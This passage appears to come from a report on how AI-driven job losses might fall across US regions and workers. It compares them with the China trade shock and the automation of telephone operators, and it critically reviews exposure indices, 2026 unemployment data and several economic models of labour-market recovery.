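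Training affects who can take the new jobs. Women born in 1890 averaged just over eight years of schooling, and those born in 1925 averaged nearly eleven. This probably made it easier for young women to move into office work, although Feigenbaum and Gross did not test this. The older operators had finished school long before and had to find new work with the skills they had. Telephone companies asked local businesses to hire them, but the lasting losses suggest this was not enough.

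The evidence on labour institutions is weaker. Germany's strong apprenticeship system and workers' say in how plants are run could help firms move people to new tasks instead of laying them off. But Germany's machinery exports were also growing, and comparing two countries cannot separate these causes. Barreto and colleagues recommend supporting displaced workers, removing barriers to changing industry or region, and preparing for future skill needs. These measures are reasonable responses to the low mobility they find, but the link between digital exposure and jobs does not show that any of the measures works.

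### How fast each shock arrived

Mechanical telephone switching spread slowly across the country but reached each city suddenly. Inventors developed it in the late 19th century, but AT&T only began to adopt it in 1919. About a third of the company's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the last manual exchanges closed in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) argue in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that adoption was slow because operators' work was tied to nearly every other part of the business. Each city prepared for two or three years, but the changeover took a few minutes.

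Robots arrived more gradually. The United States took 14 years to add one robot per thousand workers, and Austria took 13 years to add 1.5. Chinese import competition was a larger shock over a similar period. The 2021 estimates by Autor and colleagues imply that it had lowered the employment rate in a commuting zone with average exposure by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points by 2019. That is roughly three to four times the 0.39-point effect of robots by 2007, although the studies cover different years and use different methods.

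A sudden shock can do less lasting harm to a place than a slow one. Most cities absorbed the overnight loss of telephone operators' jobs, which made up nearly 2 percent of young women's employment, while areas exposed to Chinese imports still had low employment rates almost a decade after the surge levelled off. Operators were a small part of the local economy, and other employers were usually hiring. Import competition eliminated a much larger share of jobs in the hardest-hit towns, often at neighbouring firms in the same industry at the same time.

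A slow national rollout helps people already in the job only if they can use the time to prepare. Local newspapers nearly always reported the switch to dial telephones, because subscribers needed to know when to start dialling. Operators in cities that had not yet switched could also see what had happened elsewhere. Even so, many older operators were in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

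## Where AI job losses would fall and whether the China comparison holds

Dial telephones and industrial robots each replaced workers in a few occupations. AI can do some of the tasks of accountants, programmers, lawyers and clerks, who work in every industry and almost every town. Economists disagree about how evenly AI would spread job losses and whether evenly spread losses are easier to recover from.

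The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US research organisation, expects AI to do less damage than Chinese imports did. Its *AI versus the China Shock* (2026) argues that AI mainly threatens the kinds of people and places that came through the earlier shock well.

### How EIG measures the two shocks

For trade exposure, EIG adapted the measure that Autor and colleagues used in 2021. It assigned each worker the growth in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007 as a share of their industry's output. By this measure, 82 percent of American workers had no exposure, including everyone outside manufacturing, and another 14 percent had only a little. The remaining 5 percent or so, about 6 million people, worked in industries where imports grew by at least 15 percent of output. Imports grew by 54 percent of output in computers and 77 percent in footwear.

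AI has no equivalent of import statistics, so EIG measures exposure using ratings of tasks. Tyna Eloundou and co-authors asked human reviewers and an early version of GPT-4 whether AI, perhaps with extra software, could at least halve the time a task takes. An occupation's AI exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this standard. Nobody knows how high that share must be before people lose their jobs, so EIG tried several cutoffs. About 27 percent of workers are in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed, but less than 1 percent are in occupations with at least 90 percent exposed.

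Under each of EIG's definitions of AI exposure, the exposed workers are better educated and better paid than the workers who were exposed to Chinese imports. Most import-exposed workers had no education beyond high school, and 6 percent had an advanced degree. In the broadest AI group, most have at least a bachelor's degree and 18 percent have an advanced degree. The general rise in Americans' education since the 1990s does not explain this gap. Import-exposed workers were 10 percentage points more likely than the workforce of their time to have stopped at high school, while AI-exposed workers are 14 to 24 points less likely than today's workforce. About a third of import-exposed workers were in the top third of earners, compared with 43 percent of the broadest AI group and nearly two thirds of the narrowest.

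AI exposure is also spread more evenly across commuting zones than exposure to Chinese imports was. The ten zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average zone's exposure, and the next 40 had 3.2 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI have only about 1.2 times the average.

Other measures of AI exposure vary just as little from place to place. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, scored 386 metropolitan areas by the share of skills in a typical local job advert that generative AI could substantially transform. Scores average 44 and range from about 40 in Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, to 59 in San Jose, California. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that 43 percent of workers in San Jose and 31 percent in Las Vegas could see generative AI change at least half of their tasks. On an index by the data company Social Explorer, the most exposed large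 county, San Francisco, scores only 28 percent higher than the least exposed, Merced, California.

### Why spreading the losses could help

About 30 million American jobs disappear every year through layoffs and closures, even outside recessions, and most of those workers find other jobs. EIG argues that a town can absorb a few more losses this way. But if one large employer after another closes, hundreds of people apply for each opening, and shops and builders lose customers at the same time. On this view, the few million jobs lost to Chinese imports would have done little lasting harm if they had been spread evenly across the country.

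A scattered shock is also easier for the central bank to offset. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it could not cut rates just for the furniture towns of the South while other places were booming. If AI reduced spending across the country, a rate cut could help all the affected areas.

EIG's argument about workers rests partly on who lost most from Chinese competition. In earlier research by Autor and others, low-paid manufacturing workers in exposed industries lost about 1.2 years of their initial pay over 16 years, while the best-paid third, who tended to leave early, lost almost nothing. Educated places have also grown faster since 1970, and the Chicago Fed highlights a study finding that education is one cause of that growth.

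### A forecast of "wired belts"

Digital Planet, a research programme at Tufts University, expects AI to hit technology hubs and university towns much harder than other places. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026) introduces the American AI Jobs Risk Index, which projects how many jobs and how much income each area could lose over the next two to five years.

The index includes an exposure score built from task ratings, but its job-loss projections start from records of how people used Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 and Anthropic's Claude in 2025. Digital Planet estimates how often people use AI to automate each kind of work, relative to how often workers do it. These estimates are not percentages, so the researchers assume that AI already does 25 percent of the most heavily automated kind of task and scale the rest to match.

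They then assume that automation of every task will follow the same S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. If a is the share of a task that AI does now, the projected share is

a / (a + (1 − a) × e⁻⁵)

Under the formula, a task that is 1 percent automated today becomes 60 percent automated, one at 10 percent reaches 94 percent, and one at 25 percent reaches 98 percent. The 5 in the formula sets how far every task moves along the curve. The method does not convert that distance into years, so the "two to five years" in the headline is a separate judgement.

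Digital Planet converts automated tasks into job losses using a relationship that Autor and Neil Thompson estimated from data on recent decades. This relationship links an occupation's employment to how many of its tasks disappeared and whether the remaining ones needed more or less expertise. The researchers then reduce the projected losses for physical work, to zero in some occupations. They leave out new jobs that AI might create because they consider the evidence on those too limited.

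| | Slow adoption | Median case | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost | 2.7 million | 9.3 million | 19.5 million |
| Share of the 151 million jobs analysed | 2% | 6% | 13% |
| Annual income lost | $200 billion | $757 billion | $1.5 trillion |

In the median case, about 18 percent of jobs disappear in the information industry and 16 percent in finance, but less than 1 percent in hotels and restaurants. Among computer programmers, 55 percent of jobs disappear. The areas that lose the largest shares of employment include San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco and Seattle, as well as smaller university towns such as Boulder and Ann Arbor. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts told Fortune that 14 knowledge-industry metros face 3.6 times the job loss of more traditional manufacturing economies and over five times the income loss. The article, Angelo (2026), *The China shock hollowed out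 factory towns*, pairs the 9.3 million jobs with a loss of $200 billion, but that is the slow-adoption figure.

The index is useful for comparing areas under a stated set of assumptions, but the national totals are much less reliable. If a task is really 0.5 percent automated today instead of 1 percent, the formula projects 43 percent automation instead of 60. No measurement supports the 25 percent starting point that precisely. The projections also count only gross losses and leave out new jobs, so they cannot show whether an area would end up with fewer jobs.

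### Why the two maps look so different

EIG's ratio of 1.2 partly reflects how AI exposure is measured. Nearly every job has some tasks that AI could speed up, so average exposure cannot differ much between areas. Most workers had no exposure to imports, so a few areas could have many times the average.

Suppose AI could do 95 percent of some workers' tasks and 40 percent of everyone else's. The more exposed group makes up 10 percent of workers in one city and 1 percent in another. Average exposure is about 46 percent in the first city and 41 percent in the second, a ratio of 1.1. But if only the most exposed jobs disappear, the first city loses ten times as large a share of its jobs. Two cities can therefore look similar on a map of average exposure and still lose very different shares of their jobs.

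Even so, Digital Planet's own figures suggest a more even spread than for Chinese imports. The District of Columbia, the most vulnerable of the states and territories, would lose 11.3 percent of its jobs, a little under twice the national average. That ratio is well below the 5.8 for Chinese imports, although states and commuting zones are not strictly comparable.

An evenly spread shock can still be severe. If Chinese imports had eliminated 1 percent of jobs in the average area, an area with 5.8 times the average exposure would have lost 5.8 percent. In Digital Planet's median case, AI would eliminate about 6 percent of jobs in the average area, roughly the same share as in the places hit hardest by imports in this example.

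If the job losses in the median projection were spread over two to five years, they would come to between 1.9 and 4.7 million a year, equal to 6 to 16 percent of the 30 million jobs that disappear in a normal year. In the fast-adoption case, the share would be 13 to 33 percent. New jobs normally replace most of those 30 million, but the jobs AI eliminated would add to unemployment unless employers created extra jobs to replace them.

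Evidence from recessions also weakens the argument that job losses are easier to absorb when they are spread out. Moving away seems to have helped Americans less after the Great Recession than it helped younger German workers after a single mass layoff. Spreading losses out helps only while most employers elsewhere are still hiring.

### Job functions and new industries

David Autor, who helped coin the term "China shock", agrees with EIG that AI will be different, but he is less reassuring. He says AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *The gains will be substantial*, Fortune). He expects AI to affect job functions more than particular industries or regions. It might not wipe out any one profession, but it could change work more widely than trade did.

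When a furniture factory closed because of imports, its bookkeeper could do the same work at a hospital. If AI does bookkeeping, the factory and the hospital both need fewer bookkeepers, so changing employers or towns helps less, and the bookkeeper may need a new occupation.

Autor also points out that Chinese competition only hurt American manufacturers, because their rivals were suddenly charging much less. AI, by contrast, will make many firms more productive. That should help the places where they operate, since a firm that stays open keeps paying rent, taxes and suppliers. Autor still expects some of their workers to be displaced.

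Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks the comparison with China holds and is a reason for optimism. According to Rogelberg, Slok argues that cheap Chinese parts made American businesses more productive, that national unemployment stayed low, and that real manufacturing output rose by 50 percent between 2001 and 2024. He likewise expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, because cheaper services attract more customers. The number of radiologists, for example, has grown by about 10 percent in a decade even though AI can do parts of their work.

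This argument for an aggregate rebound could be right about the nation even if many towns and workers fail to recover, as happened after the China shock, when few of the new jobs went to former factory workers. New industries that grow after an AI shock could likewise hire other people or locate in other cities. Radiology is also a favourable example, because demand for scans has kept growing. Demand for some other services may not grow enough to make up for the labour AI saves.

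### Whether education would still protect people

EIG's strongest evidence is that educated, well-paid workers have coped better with several different shocks. But in most of those cases, demand for educated work was growing elsewhere. Well-paid workers could leave manufacturing because hospitals, banks and software firms were hiring them. Industrial cities with many graduates recovered partly by adding jobs in finance, education and research. In Digital Planet's projections, finance loses 16 percent of its jobs and education 8 percent, so an AI shock could cut jobs in some of the industries that helped workers and cities recover from earlier shocks.

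Some of the protection should remain, because graduates typically have more savings and are more willing to move, and AI does not take those advantages away. General skills such as writing clearly and learning quickly may also be useful in whatever new jobs appear. But a degree whose main value was access to one profession would help much less if that profession shrank everywhere. The older telephone operators were in a similar position.

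Early evidence on pay does not clearly support the idea that well-paid workers will bear the shock. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of how people use Claude to identify the most exposed. They found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3 percent for service workers, with no significant effect for top earners. The estimate for service workers probably rests on few occupations, because few service jobs involve heavy use of AI. If the general pattern is right, though, some poorly paid workers in exposed occupations are already losing out, even though average pay in those occupations is high.

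*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) also found lower pay without a detectable change in employment. Wages were 4.9 percent lower in highly exposed jobs than in little-exposed ones, and starting wages were 10.8 percent lower. Workers in exposed jobs also moved to new employers less often, as one would expect if their alternatives were shrinking.

Before ChatGPT, AI seems to have hurt less-skilled workers most. Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2024) compared US commuting zones between 2000 and 2020. They measured local exposure to AI using the growth of AI-related professions in each industry. Exposure reduced employment overall, especially among low-skilled and production workers, but increased it among the best-paid workers and those in science and engineering. AI systems in that period mostly could not write reports or computer code, so the result may not carry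 over to current ones.

### What lost salaries would do to local services

Digital Planet estimates that 38 percent of workers have jobs that AI cannot do, and that these are mostly the lowest-paid jobs. Many of these workers serve people whose jobs are at risk. If a programmer in Seattle loses their job, the nearby café and the programmer's cleaner lose some income too, though neither is exposed to AI. EIG's measure leaves out these indirect losses because it counts only the tasks within each job.

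The jobs lost in Digital Planet's median projection pay an average of about $81,000 a year, roughly a fifth more than the average for all the jobs it covers. Each loss would remove more spending than the loss of an average job, though perhaps not a fifth more, since better-paid people tend to save more. In the German districts that Gathmann and colleagues studied, about 0.4 local service jobs disappeared for each job cut in a mass layoff. The ratio for AI could be higher because the salaries are larger, or lower because the employers would still be there and might be more profitable. But much of the profit would go to shareholders who live elsewhere.

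Falling house prices could add to the damage. Prices have further to fall in expensive technology hubs than in small factory towns, and the hubs' local governments depend on taxing valuable property and high incomes. But cheaper housing would also make these cities more attractive to people who cannot currently afford them, which would help the cities keep their population.

### A very large and very fast shock

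EIG acknowledges that it could be wrong. AI agents, which carry out many steps with little supervision, might replace office workers almost as soon as a company installs them. If most of the 27 percent of workers in EIG's broadest group lost their jobs quickly, the fall in spending could be enormous. EIG concedes that comparisons with the China shock, or any other historical shock, would then be pointless.

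EIG thinks this is unlikely because replacing millions of workers would take a great deal of computing hardware, and data centres are slow to build and increasingly unpopular. A shock on that scale would also hit the whole country at once, so monetary policy could do more to offset it. Fast economic growth would also raise demand for other kinds of work.

The monetary policy argument has limits. Lower interest rates encourage people and firms to spend, but an employer can meet higher demand by buying more computing power instead of hiring. The Federal Reserve might also be reluctant to cut rates. The Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026) warns that the new chair, Kevin Warsh, is focused on inflation, which AI may push up in the short term. In the Great Recession, the Federal Reserve cut rates almost to zero, and national unemployment eventually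 recovered, but people from the hardest-hit areas were still less likely to have work in 2015.

The task ratings are another weak point in EIG's analysis. EIG prefers them to current usage figures because they describe what AI could automate, and most of the shock is still to come. But the raters had in mind the language models of 2023, which helped people draft documents faster, rather than agents that complete whole projects. New ratings would probably raise exposure most in office work, which would widen the differences between areas unless capable robots soon exposed physical work too. Digital Planet's usage records are newer, but they also predate the agents of late 2026.

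High exposure to AI may also lead to few job losses. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) cites an earlier study that rated about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate.

### Employment in exposed areas in 2026

If AI were already doing serious local damage, unemployment should be rising faster in the most exposed areas than elsewhere. The next table shows unemployment rates for the eight large metros among Indeed's ten most exposed, taken from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rates down in 27 large metro areas, up in 26* (2026).

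| Metropolitan area | Indeed exposure score | Unemployment, June 2025 | Unemployment, June 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose | 59 | 4.5% | 4.0% | −0.5 |
| Seattle | 57 | 4.7% | 5.0% | +0.3 |
| Washington | 54 | 3.9% | 4.1% | +0.2 |
| San Francisco | 53 | 4.6% | 4.2% | −0.4 |
| Austin | 52 | 3.5% | 4.1% | +0.6 |
| Los Angeles | 50 | 5.4% | 5.0% | −0.4 |
| New York | 49 | 4.8% | 4.5% | −0.3 |
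| San Diego | 49 | 4.7% | 4.4% | −0.3 |

Unemployment fell in five of the eight exposed metros. On average, the rate fell by 0.1 percentage points in these eight and rose by 0.1 points in the other 48 large metros, so there is no sign that exposed areas did worse.

San Jose, which Digital Planet expects to lose the largest share of jobs of any major metro, added 19,300 jobs in the year to January 2026, the largest gain in the country, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). It was still among the top three in May. But many companies develop AI in San Jose, so investment in the technology may be creating jobs there faster than the technology removes them.

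Seattle did worse, with unemployment rising by 1.1 points in the year to November 2025, compared with 0.3 nationally. Axios (2026) quotes Paul Turek, a state economist, naming the technology industry's shift to AI as one factor. In early 2026, he told Axios that the area had lost about 3,200 jobs in a year. Its unemployment rate had also risen above the state's, which had previously happened only in major disruptions such as the Great Recession and the pandemic.

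The job site Indeed reports that job adverts are somewhat scarcer in metros highly exposed to AI. Axios' *Charted* (2025) reports that adverts fell 37 percent in San Francisco and 35 percent in Seattle between February 2020 and October 2025, while smaller areas that rely on health care held up better. AI is not the only possible cause, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) indicates. Remote work affects many of the same occupations, and researchers estimate that it could explain 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment, according to FOX 4's *Blame this, not AI, for rising unemployment among young college graduates*.

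These comparisons are weak evidence either way about whether AI has harmed exposed areas, because comparing areas detects concentrated shocks well but evenly spread ones poorly. If AI had eliminated 1 percent of jobs nationwide in proportion to EIG's measure, the ten most exposed areas would have lost about 1.2 percent, only 0.2 points more than average. That gap would be too small to distinguish from ordinary changes, since unemployment in individual metros moved by as much as 1.3 points in a year for many reasons.

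National studies of occupations are more likely to detect an effect, and so far they have found a small one. Anthropic reports no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in highly exposed occupations since late 2022, but it finds some signs that employers have slowed their hiring of young people in those occupations. Tyler Atkinson of the Dallas Fed calculated in January 2026 that even if every young worker missing from the most exposed jobs had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be only 0.1 percentage points higher.

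Slower hiring could affect exposed cities well before layoffs do. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that employers never filled 1.5 million white-collar jobs that the United States would have had if its earlier trend had continued. Technology hubs rely on graduates moving in. If fewer come, a hub can lose young residents and their spending while its unemployment rate stays the same.

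## What models and forecasts of the AI transition assume about recovery

Estimates of exposure suggest where AI might eliminate jobs, but not whether the people and places affected would recover. Published models and scenarios handle recovery in three ways. Some assume it, for example by having a new job appear for everyone who loses one. Some leave out things that could prevent it, such as workers giving up the search for a job. Others specify how workers and employers behave and calculate whether recovery follows. A model can assume one part of the answer and calculate another. If no choice of inputs could make a model produce a lasting loss, the recovery comes from its assumptions.

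### Forecasts that rely on history

Banks and consultancies often assume that employment will recover from AI as it did from earlier technologies. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, Goldman Sachs expects unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust. McKinsey argues that technological advances often cause disruption but have eventually increased employment. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

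History gives reason to expect an aggregate rebound, but less reason to expect that the displaced workers themselves will recover, as the experience of older telephone operators shows.

The comparison with earlier technologies also assumes that AI will leave people enough other work. The economist Anton Korinek told the publication Transformer that intelligent machines could learn any new jobs more efficiently than people, leaving "nothing to switch to". In that case, earlier technologies would be a poor guide, because the workers they displaced could usually learn work that the machines could not do.

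### A model in which nobody stops looking for work

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a milder case, in which AI takes over office work but not physical work. It treats cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers, as exposed to AI, and all other occupations, such as construction and food service, as unexposed. As AI does more of the cognitive work, the economy produces more and needs more workers in the unexposed occupations, so displaced cognitive workers have to switch to those occupations.

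Two frictions slow the adjustment. Cognitive wages take time to fall, and until they do, employers lay off the workers they don't want at the current wage. Searching for work in the other group of occupations is also only 17 percent as effective in normal times as searching in one's own. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8 percent in their middle scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, partly because managers and professionals rarely move into other kinds of work even now.

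The table shows the results at the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues present the scenarios as illustrations and attach no probabilities to them.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
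| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The model calculates how much unemployment the transition causes by 2030, but it assumes the eventual recovery. AI does not shrink the labour force in the model, and every worker whom cognitive occupations no longer need eventually gets a job in another occupation. In the extreme scenario, the published formulas imply that other occupations would have to grow by about 39 percent to employ all these workers. By early 2030 they have grown by only about a third of that, and most of the workers they have not yet absorbed are unemployed. In the long run everyone earns the same wage, which is typically higher than it would have been without AI. The frictions mainly determine how long it takes to reach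 that point.

The model leaves out labour-force exit. In every month,

employed cognitive workers + employed other workers + unemployed workers = labour force

Korinek and colleagues assume in their model that anyone who leaves a job becomes unemployed and stays unemployed until they find a new one. They acknowledge that in the past much of the movement between occupations involved people entering or leaving the labour force. After plant closures and recessions, one of the main reasons employment stayed low was that people left the labour force.

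This omission affects how to read the unemployment figures. In the extreme scenario, 88.1 of every 100 people in the labour force have jobs and 11.9 are unemployed, compared with 3.8 in normal times. If the additional 8.1 gave up looking for work, the same number of people would be working, but the unemployment rate would be 3.8 out of 91.9, or 4.1 percent. A real transition could therefore be as damaging as the extreme scenario with a much lower unemployment rate.

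Pay recovers too easily in the model. A displaced worker who moves to another occupation immediately earns the standard wage there, with no penalty for lost experience. Accountants and builders earn the same before AI, so in the extreme scenario an accountant who becomes a builder earns a third more than if AI had never arrived, and about 50% more than accountants who kept their jobs. In reality, displaced workers usually take large, lasting pay cuts, especially if they change industry.

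This model also treats the country as a single labour market, so an unemployed programmer in Seattle can fill a vacancy in Houston without moving. It assumes that layoffs do not reduce spending, so no café closes when the office next door lays off its staff. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge these limits and name regional differences as a possible extension. They end the model at 2030 largely because it leaves out robotics, which could eventually take over the physical jobs that absorb displaced workers in the model.

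The 17.9 percent figure also depends on how fast cognitive wages fall. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive unemployment would be 2.6 percent, but the cognitive wage would be 42 percent below its path without AI. If wages hardly adjusted, unemployment would be 24 percent and the wage would be 3 percent above that path. Low unemployment in this model can therefore coincide with a very large loss of wages for cognitive workers.

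These losses also don't show up in national income. In the extreme scenario, Americans' total earnings from work are almost exactly what they would have been without AI, because the other occupations gain about as much as the cognitive ones lose. The cognitive occupations' share of those earnings is 31 percent smaller than it would have been without AI. Owners of capital receive nearly all of the additional GDP. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income, but note that compensation on this scale has no precedent after a technological change.

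### How a queue could push workers out

The model in *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) allows workers to leave the labour force and calculates how many do. It assumes that AI eventually automates 35 percent of work, and varies only how quickly this happens. Firms have automated 10 percent of that work at the start, and reaching 90 percent takes 14.6 years in the slower case and 4.4 years in the faster one.

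Displaced workers need retraining or other help before they can take a new job, and the country can provide only so much of it at once. The number who complete this adjustment each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

U is the number of displaced workers still in the queue, Z is the most people the system can place in a year, and ρ is the rate at which each worker would finish if there were no queue. When the queue is short, M is close to ρU, so doubling the number of workers nearly doubles completions. As the queue grows, M approaches Z and additional workers mostly wait.

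Levy Yeyati sets ρ at 1.26 a year, so a worker who faced no queue would finish in about nine and a half months on average. Z, the limit on how many workers can finish each year, is 2.6 percent of the workforce in the main case. If 5 percent of the workforce were in the queue, 2.4 percent would finish each year, and the average worker would need about two years. If the queue doubled to 10 percent, only 2.6 percent would finish each year, and the average worker would need nearly four years. Queues like this form easily in the faster transition, which displaces almost 9 percent of the workforce a year at its peak, compared with 2.6 percent in the slower one.

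Each waiting worker occasionally gets a chance to leave the labour force, for instance by claiming disability benefits or retiring, and takes it if leaving is worth more than staying in the queue. A longer queue makes staying less attractive because a new job and its pay are further away. Fast adoption also sends many retrained workers into the same occupations at once, which temporarily lowers wages there.

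The faster transition raises the share of displaced workers who leave for good from 8 to 26 percent. Displacement totals 31.5 percent of the workforce in both cases, so the share of all workers who leave for good rises from about 2.5 to 8 percent. With half as much capacity, the faster transition raises the share of displaced workers who leave for good from 24 to 45 percent.

Levy Yeyati took the 8 percent from a January 2024 survey of displaced Americans and adjusted the model to reproduce it, so it is not a finding. The survey shows who was out of the labour force on one date, and some of those people may have returned to work later. To estimate how strongly people respond to worse prospects, Levy Yeyati used evidence on extended unemployment benefits and assumed that a quarter of the people who gave up searching did so permanently. The model calculates the increase to 26 percent, but the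 result depends on these choices and on a capacity that nobody has measured.

The model also assumes that everyone who finishes retraining gets a job, although wages may have to fall for that to happen. The queue is therefore the only obstacle to reemployment. That assumption would be too optimistic if AI became able to do the new jobs while people were still training for them. In an interview with Transformer, the policy researcher Anton Leicht described this possibility as AI "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs".

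Faster adoption also brings higher productivity sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster path is worthwhile only if AI eventually raises productivity by at least a further 7.2 percent, counting the value of free time to those who stop working. If that value is excluded, the threshold is 12 percent. Of the three outside estimates used for comparison (1.4, 4.1 and 9.4 percent), only the highest exceeds 7.2 percent, and none exceeds 12 percent.

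An employer deciding when to automate has little reason to consider the queue of displaced workers waiting for help. At the peak of the slower transition, each additional displaced worker costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, by making them wait longer or give up. For a worker displaced five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. Delaying automation can therefore be better for society even when it is unprofitable for the firm. Doubling the capacity to help displaced workers reduces the cost at the peak to 0.31 years.

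### The same queue in two regions

Levy Yeyati's model has one national queue, so it makes no difference where displaced workers live. The following hypothetical extension, which is not in the paper, divides the country into two regions, each with its own retraining system. To keep the numbers simple, ρ is 1 and there are four displaced workers.

| Displaced workers in each region | Capacity in each region | Total completions a year |
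|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2.53 |
| 4 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 1.73 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 2.34 |
| 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 2.32 |

In the first row, each region completes 2 × (1 − e⁻¹), or 1.26 retrainings a year, for a total of 2.53. In the second row, all four workers compete for places in one region, which completes 2 × (1 − e⁻²), or 1.73 a year, while the other region's capacity goes unused. The number of displaced workers and the total capacity are the same, but completions are 32 percent lower. A national model with a capacity of 4 would give 2.53 in both cases.

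If one of the four workers could use the other region's system, completions would rise to 2.34, recovering about three quarters of the loss, because that worker would join a short queue and the other three would have one fewer person in theirs. A modest amount of migration or remote training could therefore help a great deal.

The last row matters more for AI, which seems likely to spread job losses more evenly than Chinese imports did. With two displaced workers in each region, total completions fall to 2.32 a year if one region has three times the other's capacity. Each worker in the higher-capacity region completes at a rate of 0.73 a year, and each worker in the other at 0.43. If a longer wait makes people more likely to give up, the lower-capacity region will also lose more of its labour force, even though AI displaced the same number of workers in both.

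### What regions and migration would add

A full regional model would also have to explain who moves. In *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019), Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro built one to study Chinese import competition. They treat each industry in each US state as a separate labour market. In every period, workers compare the prospects in their own market with those in all the others, including the option of not working, and they pay a cost if they switch. The share of workers who move from market i to market j is

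exp((βVⱼ − τᵢⱼ)/ν) / Σₘ exp((βVₘ − τᵢₘ)/ν)

Vⱼ is the value of being in market j next period, β is how much people care about the future, and τᵢⱼ is the cost of moving there. The sum covers every market, including the worker's own, where the moving cost is zero. ν measures how much people's personal reasons for moving or staying vary. When ν is larger, their moves respond less to wages.

Suppose two towns offer the same prospects, moving costs 4 units and ν is 1. Then 1.8 percent of each town's workers move in each period. If prospects in the first town worsen by 1 unit, 4.7 percent of its workers leave and only 0.7 percent of the other town's workers move in. But if prospects worsen by 1 unit in both towns, the share moving stays at 1.8 percent, because neither town has become more attractive than the other. The most important benefit of adding regions to a model of AI is that it would show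 whether displaced workers have anywhere better to go, which a model with a single labour market cannot do.

Models of this kind make strong assumptions about mobility. Caliendo and co-authors infer from past moves how hard it is to switch markets, and assume it stays equally hard after the shock. They also assume that workers foresee future wages. In their model, the difficulty of moving is the same for everyone in a market, so a 58-year-old homeowner with no savings can leave as easily as a 25-year-old renter. Newcomers to a market earn the same as people with long experience there.

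Migration after the China shock gives reason to doubt these assumptions. In the two-town example, a local shock reduces arrivals and increases departures, but in the American areas most exposed to Chinese imports, both fell. This could have happened because the alternatives were also getting worse or because people had less money to move. The formula can reproduce only the first effect.

A version for AI would also need to define markets by both occupation and industry, since AI can affect the same occupation in every industry at once. Researchers could then calculate how many people in a region move, retrain, take lower pay or stop working. The results would still depend heavily on moving costs estimated in ordinary times, when most people who moved chose to.

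### Why job losses could come before new jobs

Even if AI eventually creates as much work as it removes, the losses could come first. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a software company that uses AI to answer customers' support questions. The company already has a product and customers, so it can reduce staff time as soon as the AI works well enough. An entrepreneur can use the same AI to write a new program, but must still test it, find buyers and set up distribution before hiring many people.

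Esposito and Zhang, who both work for the company micro1, modelled these two processes. In their model, AI makes computing 50 percent more efficient and reduces the effort of starting a new project by a quarter. Companies with existing products use fewer hours of labour per unit sold, but need time to find more customers. The table shows how far total paid hours fall and when they return to their original level.

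| How AI's efficiency gain arrives | How existing products expand | Largest fall in hours | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly | At once | 0.07% | 4.1 years |
| Suddenly | Gradually | 4.6% | 3.0 years |
| Suddenly | Not at all | about 4.6% | 11.1 years |
| Over seven years | Gradually | 0.23% | 6.8 years |

The model derives the depth and timing of the dip. If existing products could expand immediately, there would be almost no dip. If they never expanded, recovery would depend on new products replacing old ones and would take more than a decade.

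In Esposito and Zhang's model, hours recover sooner after a sudden shock than after a gradual one, although they fall 20 times as far. In Levy Yeyati's model, by contrast, a faster transition does more lasting harm. The results differ because of how each model treats workers. Esposito and Zhang represent all households as a single one that adjusts its hours as wages change. In the sudden case, real wages drop by 9 percent at first, which encourages companies to expand. Nobody in their model loses skills, waits for retraining or gives up after a long search. The hours that return could also go to people other than those who lost them, as most of the new jobs did in areas exposed to Chinese imports.

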